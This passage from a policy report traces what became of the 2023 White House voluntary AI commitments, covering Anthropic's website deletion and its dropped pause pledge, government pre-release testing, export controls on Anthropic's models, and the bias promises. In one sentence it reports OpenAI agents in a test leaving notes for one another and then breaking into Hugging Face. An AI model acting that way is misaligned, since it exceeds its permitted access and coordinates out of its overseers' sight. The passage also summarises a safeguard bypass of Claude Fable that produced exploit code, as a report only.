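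The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, noticed that the White House commitments were missing from Anthropic's website and posted about it on X. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), published on 6 March, reports the group's findings. The missing promises included sharing information about AI risks and researching bias and discrimination. Anthropic appears to have removed all the 2023 commitments together, not just the one on bias that the headline mentions. It left up a separate set of promises on AI-generated sexual images, made to the Biden White House in 2024.

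Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the thread that the edit "isn't a change in substance", that it had caused some confusion and that Anthropic was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments."

People of Color in Tech reports that Clark said the removal was unintentional, but he doesn't say so in the words it quotes. He could truthfully have said that nothing of substance had changed even if someone at Anthropic had taken the entry down on purpose. His reply is clear evidence that Anthropic still professed to follow the commitments, but it doesn't establish why they disappeared from the website.

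The deletion did not itself break any of the eight promises, since none of them was to keep a list online.

### Three versions of the page

The earliest surviving version of the page is dated 19 November 2024, but part of the text is more recent. Anthropic describes its Economic Index there, a study of how people use AI across the economy, which it launched in February 2025. Someone must have edited the page after the launch without changing the date, so the date doesn't show that this version is from before the deletion.

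This copy could therefore show the page either just before the deletion or after the fix. It seems slightly more likely to show the page after the fix, because Anthropic archives the page by half-year, starting with January to June 2025, and the copy for that period is probably the last version from those months.

At the end of this copy Anthropic lists eight sets of commitments, and the 2023 commitments are fourth. The other seven are:

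- the G7's code of conduct for AI developers
- the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments
- the Seoul AI Business Pledge
- the 2024 accord on AI and elections
- child-safety principles from the nonprofit Thorn
- the White House promises on sexual images
- the Christchurch Call, which concerns terrorist content online.

The next version, which Anthropic last updated on 28 August 2025, ends with a list of the same eight sets in the same order, and the 2023 commitments are again fourth. Anthropic therefore made Clark's fix within six months, and perhaps much sooner.

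The fix was rather limited. Below each section of the page, Anthropic lists "Related Commitments". In both of these versions, each of the other seven sets appears in at least one of these lists. The 2023 commitments appear in none, even below the sections on red-teaming and information sharing, where they obviously apply. A reader could learn from the page that Anthropic had made the commitments, but not which of its practices it regarded as fulfilling them.

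Anthropic updated the page again on 23 July 2026. The notes now name the Trusted Tech Alliance and a set of commitments called New Delhi Frontier AI Impact, in addition to the seven older sets. The notes still omit the 2023 commitments, but this does not indicate a second removal, because the August 2025 notes omitted them too, while the closing list included them. It is unclear whether the closing list still includes them, so the August 2025 version is Anthropic's latest known reference to the 2023 commitments.

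The table shows what Anthropic described in each version that corresponds to the eight promises.

| Promise | Copy dated November 2024 | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Internal and external red-teaming; outside testers include the UK and US institutes | Same | Same |
| 2. Sharing information | Frontier Model Forum; work with government testers | Same | Same, plus the forum's plan to share beyond its members |
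| 3. Protecting weights | Two-party controls and checks on each user's access | Same | Same, plus a compliance framework that covers weights |
| 4. Reports of flaws | Two private bug bounties, one of them for model safety | Private bounties for models and security | Bounties for safety classifiers and security |
| 5. Labelling content | Text output only; follows research on watermarks | Text and speech; no image output to mark | Text and speech; preparing for laws on watermarks |
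| 6. Public reports | Model cards | System cards | System cards and regular risk reports |
| 7. Harms to society | Studies discrimination, among other harms | Same | Same |
| 8. Society's challenges | Customers' work in medicine, climate and education | Same, plus AI education for schools | Large programmes of its own, such as a $200 million health and education partnership |

Anthropic thus continued to describe some work under every promise, including the two that The Midas Project had singled out. In a report for the G7 dated 22 April 2025, seven weeks after the deletion came to light, Anthropic (2025) still answered most of the questions by referring readers to the page.

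Some of the descriptions are weak evidence of conduct. Anthropic lists red-teaming, for example, among techniques it "may employ". When asked in the G7 questionnaire whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, which is also part of the third White House promise, Anthropic pointed to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". In the archived copy, nothing listed under that heading is specifically about insiders. The closest match is in the next section, where Anthropic mentions two-party controls, which prevent any one person from getting access alone. By July 2026 the heading had become "Cybersecurity Safeguards".

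Anthropic's Claude models could speak by August 2025, and Anthropic described no watermark for the audio. The entry on labelling does not necessarily show a lapse, though, because the July 2023 text exempts the default voices of AI assistants. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic gives legal deadlines as the reason for its watermarking preparations, so on this promise at least, it had begun to act because of statutes.

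### Mistake, tidying or politics

The simplest explanation is that somebody made a mistake. Anthropic had recently moved the page into a bigger hub, and an entry can easily get lost in a move. After a mistake, one would expect the company to respond quickly, restore the entry and leave its described practices alone, which is roughly what happened. If an error was equally likely to hit any of the eight entries, it had a one-in-eight chance of hitting the 2023 commitments, which is not so unlikely that the loss of this particular entry needs another explanation.

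Anthropic may instead have removed the entry deliberately because it seemed redundant. The company mentions the "considerable overlap" between its frameworks in the page's introduction, and the G7 code and the Seoul commitments are more recent than the White House commitments and cover much of the same ground. If the notes below each section already left out the 2023 commitments, an editor could have cut them from the closing list without changing anything else. This explanation also fits Clark's wording better than a mistake does, because he denied a change in substance and, in the words quoted, did not call the deletion an accident.

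However, overlap could also have justified removing other commitments. Anthropic kept the Seoul AI Business Pledge, even though it appears beside the G7 code in eight of the notes in the archived copy.

The argument that the removal was political rests mainly on its timing and on which entry was removed. Anthropic had a motive. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) points out that AI companies out of favour with the Trump administration could lose government contracts and influence over policy. The article followed criticism of Anthropic by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by stressing how much the company was doing with the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025, and noting that it had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan. But this exchange took place in October, so it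 is only weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic was thinking in late winter.

The timing is also less suspicious than it looks. When the story broke, the page was about 14 weeks old, and Trump had been president for six of those weeks. An edit made at a random time in those 14 weeks would have had a more than 40% chance of falling during his presidency.

Several of Anthropic's other choices are hard to reconcile with a wish to distance itself from Biden. It launched the page after Trump had won the election. It left its other set of promises to Biden's White House on its website, though this carried little political risk because both parties supported action against sexual deepfakes. It continued to describe research on discrimination, the part of the commitments that conflicted most with the new administration's views. Clark affirmed the commitments by name as soon as the deletion drew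 attention. In August 2025, a month after the Pentagon agreement, Anthropic listed Biden's commitments on the same page where it advertised its part in the Trump White House's Pledge to America's Youth, an AI education scheme.

Anthropic's restoration of the entry is limited evidence of why it removed the commitments. Once The Midas Project had publicised the deletion, leaving them off would have looked like abandoning them, so even a company that had removed them for political reasons would have had good reason to put them back. The material Anthropic left alone before anyone complained, including its 2024 promises to the Biden White House, is better evidence.

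The removal was more likely an editorial change, careless or deliberate, than a political one. It could also have been both. Someone shortening the list might well have cut the entry associated with a president who had just left office, without being told to please the new one. Only Anthropic's internal messages or drafts could show whether that happened.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in 2026

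A year later Anthropic dropped a much more important promise, and this time it announced and defended the change. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in the version of the policy it published in February 2026.

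Anthropic cited competition, arguing that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* quotes the new policy's warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead".

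The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little good if its rivals take its place. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors and made the pledge anyway. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would set a company back, so by dropping the pledge as competition intensified, Anthropic removed the protection at about the time it might have been needed.

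Anthropic replaced the pledge with softer measures. It now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. It also turned some of its former requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including Security Level 4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights. GovAI emphasises that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the immediate change was to its commitments about future conduct.

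The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the change as the removal of a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. It attributes the change to commercial pressure, saying that frontier developers have progressively weakened their safety commitments as the profits at stake have grown. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no robust commitment of this kind either.

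Others thought politics played a part. The same week, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, was threatening Anthropic with penalties unless it gave the military unrestricted use of its models. The Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee (2026) called reports that Anthropic was stepping back from safety commitments under this pressure "deeply troubling". Foushee, a Democrat, co-chairs a House commission on AI. Engadget noted that Anthropic's announcement did not mention the dispute.

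The new policy coincided with Hegseth's demands but did not meet them. He wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement, both of which Anthropic had ruled out. The pause pledge concerned when Anthropic would build and release more powerful models. If Anthropic had been weakening its safety policy to appease the Pentagon, it would probably have started with the restrictions the Pentagon was complaining about. Instead, it publicly refused Hegseth's demands, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

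The fact that the 2025 deletion happened under Trump is not, by itself, good evidence that he caused it. Anthropic also dropped its pause pledge under Trump, in 2026, when he had been in office for thirteen months. The company had made that pledge on its own initiative, not to an earlier administration, and competition was enough of a reason to drop it.

Competition does not explain the March 2025 deletion, though, because shortening a list on its website could not have helped Anthropic train a model faster. The company also said in 2025 that it had changed nothing, whereas in 2026 it changed what it had promised. Anthropic announced the larger retreat openly, but this makes Clark's account of the smaller one only somewhat more believable, because outsiders would have noticed a rewritten safety policy anyway.

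Anthropic's 2026 decision was also partly connected to federal policy. Anthropic complained that its rivals were not bound by the same rules, and a federal law could have bound them. The change of administration had made such a law less likely, so it may have indirectly weakened Anthropic's pledge.

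## Government testing of models after the AI Safety Institute was renamed

In 2023 the companies promised to have outside experts test their models and to share information about risks with governments. The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, gave two of them a way to do both. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by May 2026 it had testing agreements with five developers. A month later the Commerce Department used its legal powers to force one of the five, Anthropic, to withdraw its newest models for more than two weeks.

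### The first two agreements

Under its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI was to get access to new models and work with the companies to study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. According to NIST, AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding. AISI could not stop a release, whatever its tests found. It did make some use of the agreements before it was renamed. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, credits it with a joint American and British evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

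The agreements also survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110. NIST updated its announcement of them on 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked the order, and the page still credits both Biden's order and the voluntary commitments. That is probably an oversight rather than a policy, but a government website still mentioned the commitments after they were removed from the White House website.

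### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not name a standard that had limited anyone. The complaint hardly fits AISI, which had no power to regulate and needed a company's agreement to test an unreleased model.

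The tasks Lutnick gave CAISI were closer to the institute's old work than his rhetoric suggested. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", all of which the companies had promised in 2023 to test for. It would also write guidelines for securing AI systems and work with other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.

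Some of this emphasis on security predates the renaming. AISI had already set up a task force called TRAINS, which brought together experts from several agencies to test AI for national security risks. NIST reports that the task force kept expanding under CAISI and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

Most of the new tasks concerned other countries. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in adversaries' AI. It would also argue against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. That task gives it some reason to go easy on the companies it tests, because a foreign regulator could cite a harsh evaluation of an American model. But companies choose whether to submit their models, and they are more likely to do so if they consider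 the office friendly.

Lutnick did not list what CAISI would stop doing, so the best guide is AISI's earlier aims. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, said in March 2024 that the institute would concentrate on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking AI-generated content. AISI also worked with allied governments. Lutnick's list includes neither watermarking nor joint testing with allies. His word "demonstrable" may also exclude dangers that are hard to measure, such as a model escaping human control, though a test can show whether a model can copy itself.

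A year later, on 29 May 2026, NIST announced that it had also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations, as the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST also said it was "restarting" the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so that group's work had evidently lapsed.

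Renaming the AI Safety Institute probably made little difference to the promise to share information with the government, since Wang and colleagues had found no sign that companies used the consortium to share it.

### Agreements with three more developers

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let CAISI examine models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

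Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. If a model refuses all of a tester's requests, the tester learns little about what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Experts from across the government can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to happen in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's 2025 list included only unclassified evaluations.

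NIST said the 2024 agreements "have been renegotiated" to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that those with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

The agreements were a clear step forward for Google and Microsoft, two large signatories of the voluntary commitments. Neither had earned the point for sharing information with the government in the 2024 scores. The agreements gave both companies a formal way to do so, along with xAI, which was never publicly named as a signatory of the commitments. NIST had credited the commitments when it announced the 2024 agreements, but it did not mention them in 2026.

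### What CAISI publishes about its results

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break the total down by company or year, or say whether it includes work done under the AISI name, so it is unclear from the total whether testing increased under Trump.

CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but for American models the public often has to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, reports that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards on a new model and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but Anthropic was trying to reassure its customers and had little reason to include any reservations.

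Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how testers got dangerous help from a model would help criminals, and a company might not hand over an unreleased model if its competitors could soon read about it. These arguments are much weaker for a list of the released models that CAISI has tested, or for a short verdict on each.

CAISI's leadership may also have been in a weak position to publish an unwelcome finding. Chris Fall had only recently become director when CAISI announced the new agreements. His predecessor, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, had reportedly been pushed out after four days.

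### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared to be very good at finding security flaws in software, and limited access to a small group of partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The White House then prepared an order on advanced AI.

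Trump was due to sign the executive order in front of technology executives on 21 May but called off the event. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a version of the order without a ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to the earlier version.

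The most important difference between the May draft and the signed order was how long the government could examine a model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days and the order up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Trump also added the commerce secretary to the officials who had to be consulted.

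The result was Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides this with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
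2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, which would get the model early so that they could, for instance, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period in the order comes before release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If a developer starts with a limited release, the government could therefore have the model well over a month before the public does.

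The order shifted the lead on this testing away from the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were to design the framework, consulting Commerce among others. The order did not require the NSA director to consult Commerce about which models to cover, and it does not mention CAISI. The NSA's expertise in hacking makes it a sensible judge of models' hacking ability, but the public can rarely inspect its work.

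The order is also much narrower than the 2023 promise on testing. A model that was unusually helpful for making biological weapons but ordinary at hacking would not meet the order's definition, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement. Trump did not restore the reporting requirement that had ended with Order 14110.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order, though Warner said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". This was true of the reporting duty, but the testing agreements had never stopped. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, but CAISI had announced testing agreements four weeks earlier.

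Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thought the order was a step in the right direction. But he feared that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days later the government did act against Anthropic, using a different power. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defence against cyberattacks.

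At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls can apply inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

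A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The same bureau had surveyed AI developers under Biden's reporting requirement.

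The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It ran its own tests and reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration.

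Outsiders could not properly judge whether the recall was justified, because Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem and the government had not made a comparable technical case in public. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. The government still issued its order three days after the release.

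The Commerce Department approved access to Mythos for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

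In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return. The company would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

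Anthropic published its own, more detailed list the same day. It promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. The first two promises closely resemble those on testing and information sharing that Anthropic had made to Biden in 2023. The 2023 promises had no penalty attached, but the Commerce Department could now punish a failure to cooperate by taking Anthropic's best models off the market again.

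### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), refers only to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI just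 sent the government a list. The memo is probably more reliable, since Altman had less reason to be diplomatic about the government when writing to his own staff.

In the same post, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending against cyberattacks. OpenAI had agreed to the request because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

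CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

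### How far the system was still voluntary

The official had a point, since no legal order compelling OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 is known. But the official overstated Order 14409 by citing it as a bar on mandatory licensing. Trump wrote only that nothing in the section on frontier models should be read as authority to create a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The order's general provisions expressly preserve the powers agencies already had, so the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order.

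People usually call an arrangement voluntary if a company can refuse without the government making it worse off. The 2024 testing agreements seem to have met that standard, since nothing suggests the government threatened any company that stayed out. But when OpenAI was weighing the White House's request in late June 2026, the government had just taken a rival's models off the market in a single evening. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, and its own explanation was about speed, but the rival's experience must have made refusal look riskier.

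Anthropic had been cooperating with the government, so it would go too far to say that the government punished it for refusing to. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time, which gives some support to Londoño's fear that the government would use its discretion against a company it was fighting. But the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a wider worry about hacking abilities, and the administration lifted the controls while the dispute was still recent.

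These episodes also addressed a gap in the 2023 commitments, which had left open how test results should affect a release. In the summer of 2026 the government's concerns delayed releases, and Anthropic changed its safeguards before its models returned. Critics of the voluntary approach had long wanted consequences of some kind, but there was no public rule about when they would follow. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

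Google had less difficulty that summer. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. This is closer to the process the order describes, in which a developer offers a model and then releases it.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

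The framework Trump had asked for in June was supposed to make this process more predictable. An official said on 3 August that it was finished, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

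Most of what is known about the framework comes from people briefed on officials' 4 August meetings with companies. They told Axios that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks", according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the 30-day review, the models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employee access. Officials from several agencies would share the work.

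The White House has not published a list of participants, so the best source is still Nolan's report that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Agreeing to a voluntary framework does not commit a company to submitting any particular model, so fewer companies could actually take part.

The apparent limits on employees' access could matter because companies often use powerful models internally long before selling them. But officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, and a review at that stage may come too late to catch problems inside the company. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the company's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review in the last month before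 release would probably have missed the start of this behavior.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and this has drawn objections from opposite directions. The exclusion spares open-model developers a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. It also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. The day after the meeting, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering extending the framework, so the exclusion may not last.

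Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and criticized "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" that might be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

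Trump's order made the test of hacking abilities classified but required neither secrecy nor publication for the rest of the framework. An attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, which agencies take part or how a company can challenge a decision. Yet CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released any of the framework on 10 September.

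### Testing before and after the change of administration

The table compares the three arrangements for testing models.

| | AISI agreements, August 2024 | CAISI agreements, May 2026 | White House framework, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, plus Anthropic and OpenAI on revised terms | No official list; at least five large companies reportedly agreed |
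| Who tests | AISI, in contact with its UK counterpart | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Officials from several agencies |
| Main concern | A range of safety risks | National security | National security, especially hacking |
| When | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| What the government has published | A description of the agreements | A description and a total number of evaluations | Only the order behind it |

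The core of the promise survived the change of administration. Companies still give the government their models before release, and more of them have agreed to do so than under Biden. The 2023 commitments deserve little credit for that growth, since the government no longer cites them and officials became much more interested in testing after Mythos. The growth also doesn't prove that the tests are better than AISI's.

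Official concerns narrowed, and hacking became the main one. This may be a sensible response to what models could do by 2026, and CAISI's remit still includes biological and chemical weapons. However, the 2023 promise on testing also covered harms to society such as bias, and neither Lutnick's list for CAISI nor Trump's June order assigns anyone to test for those.

The process has become less open, though it was only partly open under Biden. His government treated companies' answers to its mandatory survey as confidential and probably would not have published everything AISI found. But anyone could read what the companies had promised in 2023, and Wang and colleagues could score them on it. Nobody outside the process can do the same for the August framework. If a company releases a powerful model after ten days of review, or after none, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the rules, received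 an exception or was never covered.

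## The promises on bias and discrimination

The Trump administration kept testing AI models for national security risks, but it openly opposed the work on bias that companies had promised in 2023. In March 2025 the government reportedly told outside researchers to drop "AI fairness" from their aims. That July, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Companies could still keep their promises on bias, but those selling to the government now had a reason to be careful about how they did so.

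### Where bias appears in the 2023 text

Three of the eight promises mention bias. In the first, companies promised to give "significant attention" to five topics when red-teaming their models, the last of which is "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". The sixth requires public reports on new models to discuss effects on fairness and bias. The seventh makes research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination a priority. It is the vaguest of the three, but unlike the other two, it is not limited to new models above the power benchmark.

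The White House did not define bias, list the groups that companies should protect or say how much bias would be too much. As with other dangers, a company could report a bias and release the model anyway without breaking the letter of the first and sixth promises.

### The instructions to researchers

In early March 2025, NIST sent an updated research agreement to members of AISI's consortium. NIST told scientists in the agreement to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The previous agreement had encouraged work on AI models' discriminatory behaviour related to gender, race, age and economic inequality.

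Biometric Update does not reproduce the agreement, but other evidence fits its account. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, April 2025) reported that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. NIST's list of the expertise it wants from consortium members, as updated on 20 October 2026, contains none of the three terms. The list is weaker evidence because NIST has since rewritten it for other reasons, and it now includes skills such as "Super Intelligence Governance".

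Consortium members can do little to clear this up publicly, because NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, limits them to one approved public statement about the consortium. That statement describes the consortium's aim as "innovative and secure development and use of AI".

The instructions probably reached most of the companies that made the 2023 commitments, since at least fourteen of the sixteen had belonged to the consortium. But the instructions applied only to joint research with NIST, so a company could still test its own models for discrimination.

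The word "bias" still appears in the name of one of the consortium's six current task groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. NIST lists the group's subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but not discrimination. The group aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts.

### The government's risk framework

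The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST (2023) now confirms on the framework's web page that its task includes eliminating references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, before Biden took office, though NIST published it during his term and Fortune (2025) called it a Biden-era framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so there was nothing to delete on that subject.

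The framework describes trustworthy AI systems as, among other things, "fair with their harmful biases managed", and warns that AI can worsen inequitable outcomes for individuals and communities. NIST has to decide whether such passages count as references to DEI. In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, NIST still described the revision as in progress.

The revision could affect the 2023 commitments indirectly. The second promise commits companies to joining a forum for developing and adopting shared standards, and the White House gave NIST's framework as an example. If NIST removes the material on fairness, a company could adopt the weaker version and still keep that promise. The three promises that mention bias do not depend on the framework.

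### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, the day the White House released the plan. Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives two principles for the large language models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
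- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order applies only to the models agencies buy, so a developer could sell the government a specially configured model and offer a different one to the public. Trump also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. Michigan Public (2025) described the order too broadly when it reported that it bans contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias.

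Contracts must let an agency charge the vendor for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period.

In December 2025, a White House budget office memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), explained how to apply the order. It restates the neutrality principle without the order's words "such as DEI" and doesn't mention DEI anywhere else. The memo is therefore milder than the order, but it does not replace the order's wording.

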